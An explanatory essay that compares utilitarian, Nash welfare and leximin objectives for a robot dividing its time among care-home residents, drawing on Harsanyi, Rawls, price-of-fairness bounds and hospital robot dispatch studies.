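# Which Welfare Function Should a Robot Serving Several People Optimize?

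## How a welfare function decides who gets a robot's time

A robot that serves several people has to divide its help among them because it can't be in two rooms at once. A welfare function is a rule for comparing the possible divisions. For each division, it combines numbers for how much each person benefits into a single number, which the robot tries to make as large as possible. The idea comes from welfare economics, the study of how a society should distribute limited resources. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) traces the field's formal foundations to work written between 1881 and 1920 by the economists Edgeworth, Marshall, Pareto and Pigou. Researchers in machine learning and robotics now use the same functions to set a machine's goal, and the choice of function can completely change who gets the machine's help.

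### Sixty-six minutes for three residents

A care robot has 66 minutes to spend on three residents of a care home. Ana gains 3 units of benefit from each minute she receives, Ben gains 2 and Cora gains 1. The robot might be leading exercises, which Ana picks up at once, while Cora is hard of hearing and needs most of them repeated. The three residents are the robot's recipients, the people among whom it divides its help. A recipient's utility is a number that measures how much they benefit. People disagree about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's, but this example assumes that a unit means the same for all three. To keep the arithmetic short, it also assumes that the sixtieth minute does as much good as the first, which is seldom true of real help.

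| Objective | Minutes (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Utilities (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 66, 0, 0 | 198, 0, 0 | 198 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 22, 22, 22 | 66, 44, 22 | 132 | 22 | 63,888 |
| Leximin | 12, 18, 36 | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | 36 | 46,656 |

A utilitarian robot maximizes the sum of utilities. Each minute of its time gives Ana 3 units of utility, Ben 2, and Cora 1, so it spends all 66 minutes with Ana.

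Nash welfare is the product of the utilities. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to the two-party bargaining problem has the same form. If Ana, Ben and Cora get *a*, *b* and *c* minutes, the product is 3*a* × 2*b* × *c*, or 6*abc*. The rates 3, 2 and 1 only multiply the product by 6, so they don't affect the division. Three numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so each resident gets 22 minutes. Maximizing the geometric mean of the utilities, or the sum of their logarithms, gives the same division, and the logarithms make it easier to see why. One more minute for somebody who has already had *t* minutes raises the logarithm of their utility by about 1/*t*, whatever their rate, so the next minute should go to whoever has had the fewest.

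The maximin objective, which many authors call egalitarian, is to maximize the utility of the worst-off recipient. To bring all three residents to a utility of *u*, the robot needs *u*/3 minutes with Ana, *u*/2 with Ben and *u* with Cora, or 11*u*/6 minutes in total. The robot has 66 minutes, so the highest utility all three can reach is 36.

Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaking rule. Among the divisions that are best for the worst-off recipient, it selects the one that is best for the second worst-off, then breaks any remaining ties by the third, and so on. The two objectives give the same result in the table, but they would differ if, say, Cora fell asleep after 10 minutes. Her utility could not rise above 10, so maximin would rank equally all divisions that give her those 10 minutes and give Ana and Ben at least 10 units each, including one that leaves the robot idle for half an hour.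 Under leximin, the robot would spend the remaining 56 minutes on Ana and Ben, giving Ana 22.4 minutes and Ben 33.6, for 67.2 units each.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) points out that leximin ranks lists of utilities, but no function that gives each list a single number can fully reproduce its ranking. Strictly speaking, then, leximin is not a welfare function. A weighted sum can approximate it as closely as one likes if the weights fall steeply enough from the worst-off recipient to the best-off. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the robot in the example already chooses 12, 18 and 36 minutes. The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means, in which a single adjustable number sets how much extra priority the worse-off receive.

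Moving from the first row of the table to the second reduces total benefit by 66 units, a third of what was available, but raises Ben's benefit from 0 to 44 and Cora's from 0 to 22. Moving to the third row reduces the total by another 24 units. Cora gains 14, while Ben loses 8 and Ana loses 30.

### Three tests for an objective

Economists compare welfare functions by their general properties. The most basic, Pareto optimality, applies to outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal when the robot cannot make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. All three divisions in the table meet this requirement, as does every other division that uses all 66 minutes, because each minute benefits whoever gets it and giving Cora more would take time from Ana or Ben. The requirement therefore rules out only divisions that leave some of the robot's time unused. Endriss considers Pareto optimality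 a very convincing requirement but a very weak guide, since giving everything to one person usually satisfies it.

Maximizing the sum always leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, and so does leximin. Maximin may not, as the example of Cora sleeping shows. Maximizing Nash welfare leads to a Pareto optimal outcome as long as the robot can give everyone something. If one recipient is stuck at zero, the product is zero whatever the others get, so the robot has no reason to help the others.

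An objective is anonymous if it ignores which person receives which utility. If Ana and Cora exchange utilities, so that 66, 44, 22 becomes 22, 44, 66, an anonymous objective ranks the two outcomes equally. All four objectives satisfy this. Even a rule that gives Ana the entire afternoon can be anonymous, because it would have given Cora the 66 minutes if she had been the one with 3 units a minute. Anonymity rules out favoritism toward a person but allows favoritism toward a trait, such as benefiting quickly from a robot, so it may not reassure a resident whose deafness slows everything down.

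The transfer principle, or Pigou-Dalton principle, is the first of these tests to concern inequality. It holds that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, improves the outcome. Whether the sum passes depends on the wording. Endriss requires only that such a transfer never make the outcome worse, which the sum satisfies trivially because the transfer leaves it unchanged (2 + 6 and 4 + 4 are both 8). *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) requires that the transfer make the outcome strictly better, which the sum fails. Nash welfare passes the strict version when all utilities are positive (4 × 4 is 16, while 2 × 6 is only 12). Leximin passes it too. Maximin passes only the weak version, because some transfers don't change the minimum, such as one that turns utilities of 10, 30 and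 50 into 10, 40 and 40.

The transfer principle covers only transfers in which no utility is lost, and a robot dividing its time can rarely make one. Moving a minute from Ana to Cora lowers Ana's utility by 3 and raises Cora's by 1. Suppose each person starts with 22 minutes and the robot moves one minute from Ana to Cora. The three utilities become 63, 44 and 23, so the sum drops by 2 and the product falls from 63,888 to 63,756. A robot that maximizes Nash welfare would therefore leave the minute with Ana. Under leximin, it would move that minute and many more, until all three utilities were 36. Under the utilitarian objective, it would move minutes from Cora to Ana. Most of the disagreement among the objectives is about how much total benefit to give up for those who have least, which the transfer principle does not address.

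### What a robot has to divide

A robot may have to share out more than its time. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, mentions tools, the robot's gaze, a caregiving robot's support for different patients, and the tasks a factory robot assigns to different workers. Claure also notes that algorithms for loans or university admissions make one decision about each applicant, whereas a robot in a team makes allocation decisions continuously. A slight preference for Ana, repeated every few minutes, can add up to a large one by the end of the week.

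Which quantity a designer wants to equalize also matters. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) defines fairness as how equally individuals in a group receive resources, but notes that people accept unequal shares when this improves the group's result. By that definition, the second row of the table is the fairest, with 22 minutes for each person. Someone who cares about equal benefit would pick the third row, in which Cora gets three times as many minutes as Ana.

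Robots already work in places where such choices come up. In February and March 2025, ten residents with dementia in a Canadian care home shared one PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch and voice. *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions of about 40 minutes, twice a week, in which residents took turns with the robot for roughly 5 to 10 minutes each while the others looked on. That leaves room for between four and eight turns per session, so if all ten residents had come and wanted a turn, some would have gone without or had less time. PARO did not choose whom to visit, so people divided its time, but the problem was the same kind as the one with 66 minutes.

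A robot serving a group has to divide its time among people for some activities but not others. In Saxony, the aid organization Johanniter is testing a social robot named Navel in three facilities for older people. According to Radio Dresden's *Sachsens Johanniter testen Roboter in der Seniorenbetreuung*, Navel holds conversations, accompanies memory games and gets people to sing together. A whole room can take part in a song at once, but the time Navel spends in a private conversation with one person is unavailable to everyone else.

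Hospital wards that share a robot often compete for an earlier place in its queue. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) reports that HCA Florida JFK Hospital has deployed robots that carry specimens, medications and equipment. Even if such a robot eventually completes every delivery, one ward's medication arrives before another's, so some rule has to set the order.

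### Why every rule for whom to serve first favors somebody

Even a plain operating rule distributes benefits in some pattern, so a designer cannot use one to avoid these philosophical questions. First come, first served favors residents who can reach the call button and do not hesitate to press it, and going to the nearest person favors whoever has the room beside the charging station. A designer can assess either rule, like any row in the table, by its effect on the total and on the person who ends up worst off.

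Rosenfeld and Xu argue that an unweighted average, though it looks neutral, embodies the utilitarian view of how value should be distributed. Their main example is a program that maximizes the accuracy of its predictions about people. When it can't be right about everyone, choosing a program also means choosing who gets the correct predictions. The same is true of a robot whose makers ask it to complete as many tasks as possible. Fan and colleagues imagine a logistics company that trains a program to maximize completed deliveries. Deliveries go up, but then complaints come in from places where the service has become much worse. The program neglected those places, without being told to, because tightly packed addresses with many parcels were an easier way to raise the count.

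Studies of hospital dispatch offer less clear-cut examples. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) examines a rule that assigns requests to robots according to their priority, the time left before their deadline and the robots' expected queue. With a single robot, the rule freed 447.9 minutes of staff transport time per 100 beds per day, but it also raised the share of late deliveries by about 9 percentage points, to 15.3%. Whether the staff time saved justifies the additional late deliveries depends on how much weight the interests of staff and of the people waiting should each get. A welfare function would make those weights explicit.

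Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, replayed 33,079 recorded requests from a university hospital in a simulation. One dispatch rule ignored the staff needed to load and receive what a robot carries. With robots handling the same share of requests, it did worse than a rule that forecast staff support, by 0.090 weighted minutes per request, because it sent urgent requests to robots while those staff were busy. The average loss is small, but it came from urgent requests, and nobody had decided that those should wait.

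### One reward for each recipient

With 66 minutes and three fixed rates, a programmer can work out the division by hand. In a real care home, people nap, fall ill and change their minds, so a robot might instead learn what to do by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and gradually shifts toward the actions that bring the most reward over time. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it knows.

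Ordinarily the reward is one number. Fan and colleagues use a list of numbers instead, a vector with one entry for each recipient. At every step the robot observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives such a vector. A recipient's return is the total of that recipient's rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, so that the returns also form a vector:

G = **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …

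Here **r**₁ is the vector of rewards at the first step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. We can leave the discount out of the running example. A minute with Ana brings the reward vector (3, 0, 0), a minute with Ben brings (0, 2, 0), and a minute with Cora brings (0, 0, 1). A policy of always going to Ana has returns of (198, 0, 0), and a policy of taking turns has returns of (66, 44, 22).

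Always going to Ana is better for her, and taking turns is better for Ben and Cora. The learning program cannot rank the two policies until someone supplies a welfare function that turns each vector of returns into one number. Under the sum, always going to Ana scores higher, 198 to 132, but under the product, taking turns does, 63,888 to 0. Fan and colleagues give a starker example, in which an equally weighted sum ranks utilities of 10 and 0 above utilities of 4 and 4.

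Giving the neglected person's rewards more weight in the sum doesn't ensure that the robot shares its time. When the engineers in the story of the logistics company try this, other places lose their service. If the care robot counts Cora's rewards four times, a minute with her is worth 4 and a minute with Ana is worth 3, so the robot spends the whole afternoon with Cora. If the weights are 1 for Ana, 1.5 for Ben and 3 for Cora, every minute is worth 3, so all divisions of the 66 minutes tie, including the one in which Ana gets everything. No choice of weights makes 22 minutes each, or 12, 18 and 36, the single best division. Nash welfare and leximin can single out a shared division because under them the value of Cora's next unit depends on how much she and the others already have.

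## The case for maximizing the total benefit

Utilitarians hold that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Anyone who wants the robot to move a minute from Ana to Cora therefore has to explain why Cora's gain of 1 unit matters more than Ana's loss of 3.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham told readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on each individual and take the balance. But Bentham gave no argument for adding benefits rather than combining them in some other way, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The economist John Harsanyi gave one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), where he derived a sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk.

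### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance. It has three premises:

- Each individual follows expected utility theory. There are numbers for the possible outcomes such that the individual always prefers the lottery with the higher average, weighting each outcome by its probability.
- The planner, who in this case is whoever sets the robot's objective, also follows expected utility theory.
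- The planner respects unanimity. If nobody thinks lottery A is worse than lottery B, the planner doesn't either, and if somebody also thinks A is better, the planner ranks A above B.

It follows that the planner's number for an outcome is a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers, with a positive weight for each person.

Suppose the care home robot picks one of the three residents at random and spends all 66 minutes with that person. Ana has a one in three chance of 198 units, so her expected utility is 66. Ben's is 44 and Cora's is 22. Those are the utilities they would get from 22 minutes each. If the numbers describe how the residents rank lotteries, all three are indifferent between the draw and the equal division, so the planner must be indifferent too.

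A planner who adds utilities passes this test. The draw produces a total of 198, 132 or 66, and the average of these is 132, the same as the total from the equal division. A planner who multiplies utilities fails, because every result of the draw scores 0 and the equal division scores 63,888. A planner who looks only at the lowest utility also fails, because the draw scores 0 and the equal division scores 22.

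The general argument is similar. If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, so the planner's score can depend only on the list of expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two, and the planner's score must also be the average of the two lotteries' scores. A function that preserves averages for every possible mixture must be linear. One more unit of expected utility for Ana therefore always adds the same amount to the score, however much she and the others already have, and that amount is her weight.

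Many people would still say that the equal division is better than the draw, which always leaves two residents with nothing, but they then have to give up a premise. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject unanimity about lotteries. The economist Peter Diamond instead objected, in 1967, to holding the planner to expected utility theory. Relaxing unanimity only slightly doesn't help much, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations still leave the planner close to a weighted sum.

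The theorem does not make the weights equal. Expected utility theory does not fix each person's zero point or unit of measurement. If we multiply all of Cora's numbers by three, she still makes the same choices among lotteries, but a minute with her now adds as much to the sum as a minute with Ana. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities is itself meaningful. A utilitarian needs both a common unit for different people's gains and anonymity to reach the plain sum.

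A designer who adds up people's preferences has to choose a common unit for them. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each stakeholder's priorities by a list of weights, rescales every list to the same geometric length, and averages them. Optimizing the average is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the stakeholders' rescaled utilities. The paper also mentions the option of making each list add up to 1 instead. The choice affects how much influence each stakeholder has. A stakeholder who cares equally about two criteria gets a weight of about 0.71 on each under the first method but only 0.5 on each under the second, while a stakeholder who cares about only one criterion gets a weight of 1 on it under both.

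### The impartial observer

Another of Harsanyi's arguments leads directly to equal weights. Applied to the robot, it has an observer choose how the robot divides its time without knowing which resident they will be, with an equal chance of being each. Harsanyi argued that this is the moral point of view, since it gives everyone's interests the same weight. The observer's expected utility is then "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals", in a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. For a fixed number of people, the division with the highest mean also has the highest sum.

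In the care home, the observer expects 66 units if the robot spends the whole afternoon with Ana, 44 if it divides its time equally, and 36 if it equalizes benefits. An observer who follows expected utility theory therefore gives Ana all the time, despite a two in three chance of being Ben or Cora and getting nothing.

That looks reckless, and the philosopher John Rawls thought that people in that position would guard against the worst outcome instead. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the utilities are already supposed to include the observer's attitude to risk. If the observer would refuse the gamble, then the numbers 0 and 22 understate the difference between no help and a little help and should be corrected. Harsanyi's argument also assumes that the observer can compare a minute as Ana with a minute as Cora.

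### Preferences under risk and well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's conclusion isn't utilitarianism. The theorem uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which represent how a person ranks lotteries. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the theorem doesn't show that these utilities are the same as well-being.

Suppose Ben is indifferent between 16 minutes for certain and a coin toss between 64 minutes and none. If no time has a utility of 0, then 64 minutes must have twice the utility of 16. His choices fit two explanations. The last 48 minutes may do him only as much good as the first 16, or every minute may do him the same good and he dislikes gambling. If the second explanation is right, his utility might be the square root of his well-being, and a planner who adds up such utilities gives extra priority to people who are worse off. For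 example, moving two people from well-being of 36 and 4 to 20 each leaves total well-being unchanged but raises the sum of the square roots from 8 to about 8.9. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism.

Harsanyi replied that Sen accepted the formula and merely refused to call the quantities in it welfare, a refusal he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was still right. Before decision theory, people could say that one outcome was better for Ben than another, but words such as "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning that settled whether one improvement was twice as large as another. In Greaves's view, Harsanyi proposed a reasonable way to make "well-being" precise and then showed that utilitarianism, in that sense, is true. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", although she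 accepts the separate criticism that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

Even if Greaves is right, the theorem supports adding up numbers only if they represent people's choices under risk. A care robot is more likely to record how many exercises a resident completes or how long a conversation lasts. The theorem doesn't support adding up those measurements unless someone shows that they match the utilities it requires.

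### Neglect and diminishing returns

The most obvious objection to the utilitarian division is that Ben and Cora get nothing. Utilitarians can reply that this result depends on assuming that the sixtieth minute does as much good as the first. If a resident's benefit is instead the square root of the product of their rate and their minutes, the sixty-sixth minute with Ana adds only about 0.1 units, while a first minute with Cora adds 1. To maximize the total, the robot should move time between residents until another minute would do equal good for each of them. Under this formula, that happens when minutes are proportional to rates, so Ana gets 33, Ben 22 and Cora 11.

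| Objective | Minutes (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Utilities (Ana, Ben, Cora) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 33, 22, 11 | 9.95, 6.63, 3.32 | 19.9 |
| Nash welfare | 22, 22, 22 | 8.12, 6.63, 4.69 | 19.4 |
| Leximin | 12, 18, 36 | 6, 6, 6 | 18.0 |

When returns diminish, maximizing total welfare can even favor the people who have least. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) studies an administrator who distributes aid to people with welfare between 0 and 1. Aid raises each recipient's welfare by the same fixed amount, up to a maximum of 1. People near the top therefore gain less, and the administrator can maximize total welfare by helping those with the lowest welfare first.

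That result depends on everyone below the top gaining equally from aid, so the reply fails for people who are hard to help at every level. Cora gets the fewest minutes in the new table because she benefits slowly, and she ends up with a third of Ana's benefit. If her hearing worsened until her rate fell from 1 to 0.1, the robot would give her about 1.3 minutes. The square root guarantees her some time because it makes the first moments of help extremely valuable. With other curves, maximizing the sum can leave a person out entirely when their first minute would do less good than the last minute the robot spends with somebody else.

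Organ allocation raises the same problem. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), 43,617 patients joined the kidney waiting list in 2021, while surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. A policy that only maximized the total quality-adjusted years of life gained could disadvantage groups of patients who gain fewer such years from a transplant.

Jacobsen and Kohli acknowledge that the sum ignores how welfare is distributed. They use it anyway, partly because it is less sensitive to any one person's data than the product or the minimum, both of which fall to 0 if one person's welfare is 0. This matters for their work on protecting individuals' privacy, and it would also matter for a robot with imperfect sensors. If each resident gets 22 minutes and a faulty microphone makes the robot record Cora's benefit as 0 instead of 22, the sum falls from 132 to 110, while the product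 falls from 63,888 to 0.

### The price of fairness

Utilitarians can also measure how much the other objectives reduce total benefit. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined that price as the share of the largest possible total that a group loses by choosing a fairer division. When every minute does the same good, the care home loses 33% of the total under Nash welfare and 45% under maximin. When benefit grows with the square root of the minutes, it loses only about 2% and 10%.

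Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis also calculated how high the price can go. They assumed that each of *n* people could reach the same maximum utility if the planner put that person first, and that the planner can also produce any mixture of two possible divisions. Under those assumptions, *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives their limits as:

Nash welfare: 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*

Maximin: 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)²

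The limits are 8.6% and 11.1% for two people, 17.9% and 25% for three, and 44% and 64% for nine. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers the limit for Nash welfare to 6.7% for two people and 16.7% for three.

An example with nine residents shows where the loss comes from. Three of them would each need a third of the robot's afternoon to reach their full utility of 1, and the other six would each need all of it. A utilitarian robot serves the three quick residents fully, for a total of 3. A robot that maximizes Nash welfare gives everybody a ninth of the afternoon, so the quick residents get 1/3 each and the slow ones 1/9 each, for a total of 5/3. The group loses 4/9 (44%) of the possible benefit, which is exactly the limit.

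Ana, Ben and Cora don't have equal maximums, as the limits for three people assume. The whole afternoon would bring them 198, 132 and 66 units respectively, so the losses of 33% and 45% can exceed those limits. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also has formulas for unequal maximums. For these three, the Nash welfare formula gives a limit of about 34%, so the care home's 33% loss is close to the worst case. The maximin formula gives a limit of about 41%. The 45% loss exceeds this limit because the formula covers a different version of maximin, which maximizes the lowest share that anyone gets of their own maximum, rather than the lowest utility. In the care home, this version gives everyone 22 minutes, or a third of their maximum, and loses 33%.

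Fairness can reduce the total benefit most when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. With three people, the loss can then approach two-thirds of the total. A large loss may therefore mean only that some people are hard to help, which is why maximizing the total neglects them. Measuring the loss also requires comparing utilities between people. If we rescale each resident's utility so that their maximum is 1, every minute adds 1/66 to the total whoever gets it, and dividing the time equally doesn't reduce the total. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* considers such rescaling legitimate when utilities only represent preferences, but not when they measure something with a value of its own, such as years of life or money.

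### When recipients hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which restates the theorem for machine learning, notes that it fails when people's preferences depend on subjective probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a machine should do when it serves two parties who assign different probabilities. The parties might be a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with a powerful AI system.

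In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will find a cake and decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, both get 20. If they agree instead that Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to splitting the cake.

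A robot that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is below 1/3 and Bob has the rest, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its color. If her weight is above 2/3, it gives Alice the whole cake, and if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits the cake. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these choices, but Critch shows that at least one of the two people still expects less than 27.

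Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy, judged by what each person expects in advance, must use each person's own beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit them. It must also multiply each person's weight by the probability they had assigned to what the robot then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Her weight is now nine times his, so she gets the cake. If they had shared beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and the robot would maximize Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

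These shifts compound. Suppose that each morning Ana thinks the exercise group has an 80% chance of meeting, and Ben thinks it has a 40% chance. Every morning that it meets, Ana's weight doubles relative to Ben's. If they started with equal weights, her weight is 32 times his after five such mornings in a row.

The robot would then reward good predictions rather than respond to need. A resident with dementia who often misjudges what will happen could lose nearly all priority, even though the policy looked attractive to them at the start. Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough for a good agreement, and also warns that people may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

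Another response questions whether a planner should defer to people's beliefs at all. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who argue that people have authority over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference. On that view, the robot should use its own best estimate of the probabilities for everyone. It could then keep its weights fixed, but it would pass up some bets that every recipient would have accepted.

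## The case for putting the worst-off person first

Under leximin, the robot gives up time with Ana and Ben so that Cora can benefit as much as they do. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) gives the best-known defense of choices like this one.

### Rawls's argument from behind the veil

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents or even what they value, so they can't tailor the principles to suit themselves. They begin with equality, because nobody can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less. They then allow an inequality only if it leaves everyone better off, since whoever gains least has in effect a veto. This leads to the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only when they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.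 Equal liberties and fair opportunity take precedence over it.

Rawls compares this principle with the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty, which is to pick the option whose worst result is best. People would choose that way if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society. Rawls accepts that the rule is usually a bad guide, but thinks it is reasonable when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum the rule secures, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options.

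Someone who does not know which resident they will be faces a worst result of 0 if the robot spends the afternoon with Ana, 22 if it divides its time equally, and 36 under leximin. If going without help would be intolerable, the third condition rules out spending the afternoon with Ana, but it doesn't rule out equal time unless 22 units would be intolerable too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later made a similar concession about societies, accepting that the maximin rule alone can't justify the difference principle against views that guarantee basic liberties and a decent minimum and then maximize average utility. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) had already called the rule for uncertain choices and the principle of fairness "two very different things".

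Rawls's main argument then became reciprocity, the idea that the better-off should never gain at the expense of the worse-off. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that the later version measures gains from an equal division of income and wealth. For the robot, the nearest equivalent is an equal division of its minutes. Because the total is fixed, nobody can get more time without someone else getting less. An unequal division could still benefit everyone if, say, ten extra minutes taught Ana to lead the exercises and she then helped the others. Otherwise, reciprocity supports 22 minutes each, and equalizing benefits at 36 units needs another argument.

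### Harsanyi's reply about probabilities

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, denied that rational people behind the veil would use maximin. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying there. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin favors the dull job however unlikely a crash is.

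Rawls's first condition is supposed to prevent such absurdities, because people behind the veil know nothing about the probabilities. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid acting on some probabilities. If you choose a bet paying $100 if a candidate wins over one paying $100 if the candidate loses, you show that you think a win is at least as likely as a loss. A person who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that belief. He thought someone with no information should assume they have an equal chance of being each person, as his impartial observer does.

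In the care home, no fixed chances of being Ana, Ben or Cora make 36 units each the single best choice for someone who maximizes expected utility. If the chances are 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11 respectively, every division of the 66 minutes has an expected utility of 36. With any other chances, the best division gives at least one resident no minutes. Maximin works as if Rawls's enemy set the odds after each choice, so that the chooser always became whoever had the least.

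The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives a Rawlsian answer to Harsanyi. People behind the veil choose once and cannot renegotiate, and all their later prospects depend on the result, so caution is rational even for people who like gambling. This argument is stronger for a robot that brings urgent medication, where one bad result may be irreversible, than for one that helps residents exercise. A resident who misses exercises today may get more time tomorrow, and the care home can change the robot's objective.

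Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about morality more than about decision theory. Rawls's version of the veil of ignorance models autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi's models an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If so, neither a better theory of rational choice nor experiments on what people choose behind an artificial veil would settle their dispute.

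### From a society to a single machine

Rawls applies the difference principle to the "basic structure" of society, not to every decision about who gets what. This structure consists of institutions such as the constitution, markets and property, which shape people's prospects from the start of life. Rawls warns that the same principles may not work for private associations or smaller groups.

The robot's problem is very close to what Rawls calls allocative justice, which is dividing a given collection of goods among particular people who have known desires and needs and did not produce the goods together. Rawls writes that it is natural in that case to share according to desires and needs, or even to maximize total satisfaction. The residents did not produce the robot's 66 minutes, so his own theory gives little support for dividing them by maximin.

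The difference principle also doesn't cover care for people with serious disabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls came to define the least advantaged as people who take full part in economic cooperation but earn the least, and he meant other principles to cover the needs of people permanently unable to work. He did not intend the difference principle for many of the people a care home serves.

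Rawls defended maximin as "a macro not a micro principle", meant for large institutions and not for a doctor deciding how to treat patients. Harsanyi thought this was a poor defense. He replied that the same question arises for hundreds of thousands of patients when a country decides how to use its medical resources, and asked how many people it takes before different moral principles apply. His point about scale matters for robots, because a manufacturer that puts one objective into 100,000 of them is setting something like a policy.

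Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems, such as those that influence decisions about bail, loans and welfare, already help form society's basic structure. Gabriel argues that principles of distributive justice should apply to these systems because they affect whether society stays fair over time and profoundly affect people's life chances. For systems outside the basic structure, Gabriel finds the case inconclusive. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, notes that scholars disagree about whether the basic structure includes only legally coercive institutions, but applies Rawls's principles to every organization that provides or deploys AI.

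By Gabriel's criteria, a system that assigned home-care hours across a country would be a strong candidate for the difference principle, but a single robot leading an afternoon's exercises would not. A designer who wants that robot to put the worst-off person first can still appeal to economics, where economists have derived leximin from general conditions on how to rank outcomes.

### Leximin, and how to compute it

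Leximin compares two outcomes by sorting each one's list of utilities from lowest to highest. The better outcome is the one with the higher utility at the first position where the sorted lists differ. If the sorted lists are identical, the outcomes are equally good.

Maximin ranks (10, 10, 40) and (10, 30, 30) equally, because the lowest utility is 10 in both. That is too coarse for someone concerned with the people who have least, since the first outcome leaves two people at 10 and the second leaves only one. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities, and ranks the second outcome higher because 30 is more than 10.

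Rawls also stated this version of his principle, but thought a society would be unlikely to need it. He expected that when the better-off could gain a great deal, there would also be some way to help the worst-off. A robot can't rely on that, because once Cora has fallen asleep, nothing it does for Ana will help Cora.

When the robot can divide its time as finely as it likes, it can find the leximin division in steps:

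1. Find the highest level that everyone can reach together.
2. Fix the utility of each person who can't rise above that level without pushing somebody else below it.
3. Raise the remaining people together as far as possible while keeping the fixed utilities, fix whoever can't rise further, and repeat until everyone is fixed.

Suppose Cora will fall asleep after 10 minutes with the robot and Ben can spend only 24 minutes with it. The robot first raises all three residents to 10 units. Cora can't go higher, so it fixes her utility there. It then raises Ana and Ben together to 48 units, Ben's maximum, and fixes his. Ana gets the rest of the afternoon, so the final division is 32 minutes for Ana, 24 for Ben and 10 for Cora, with utilities of 96, 48 and 10. Each round fixes at least one person's utility, so three residents never need more than three rounds.

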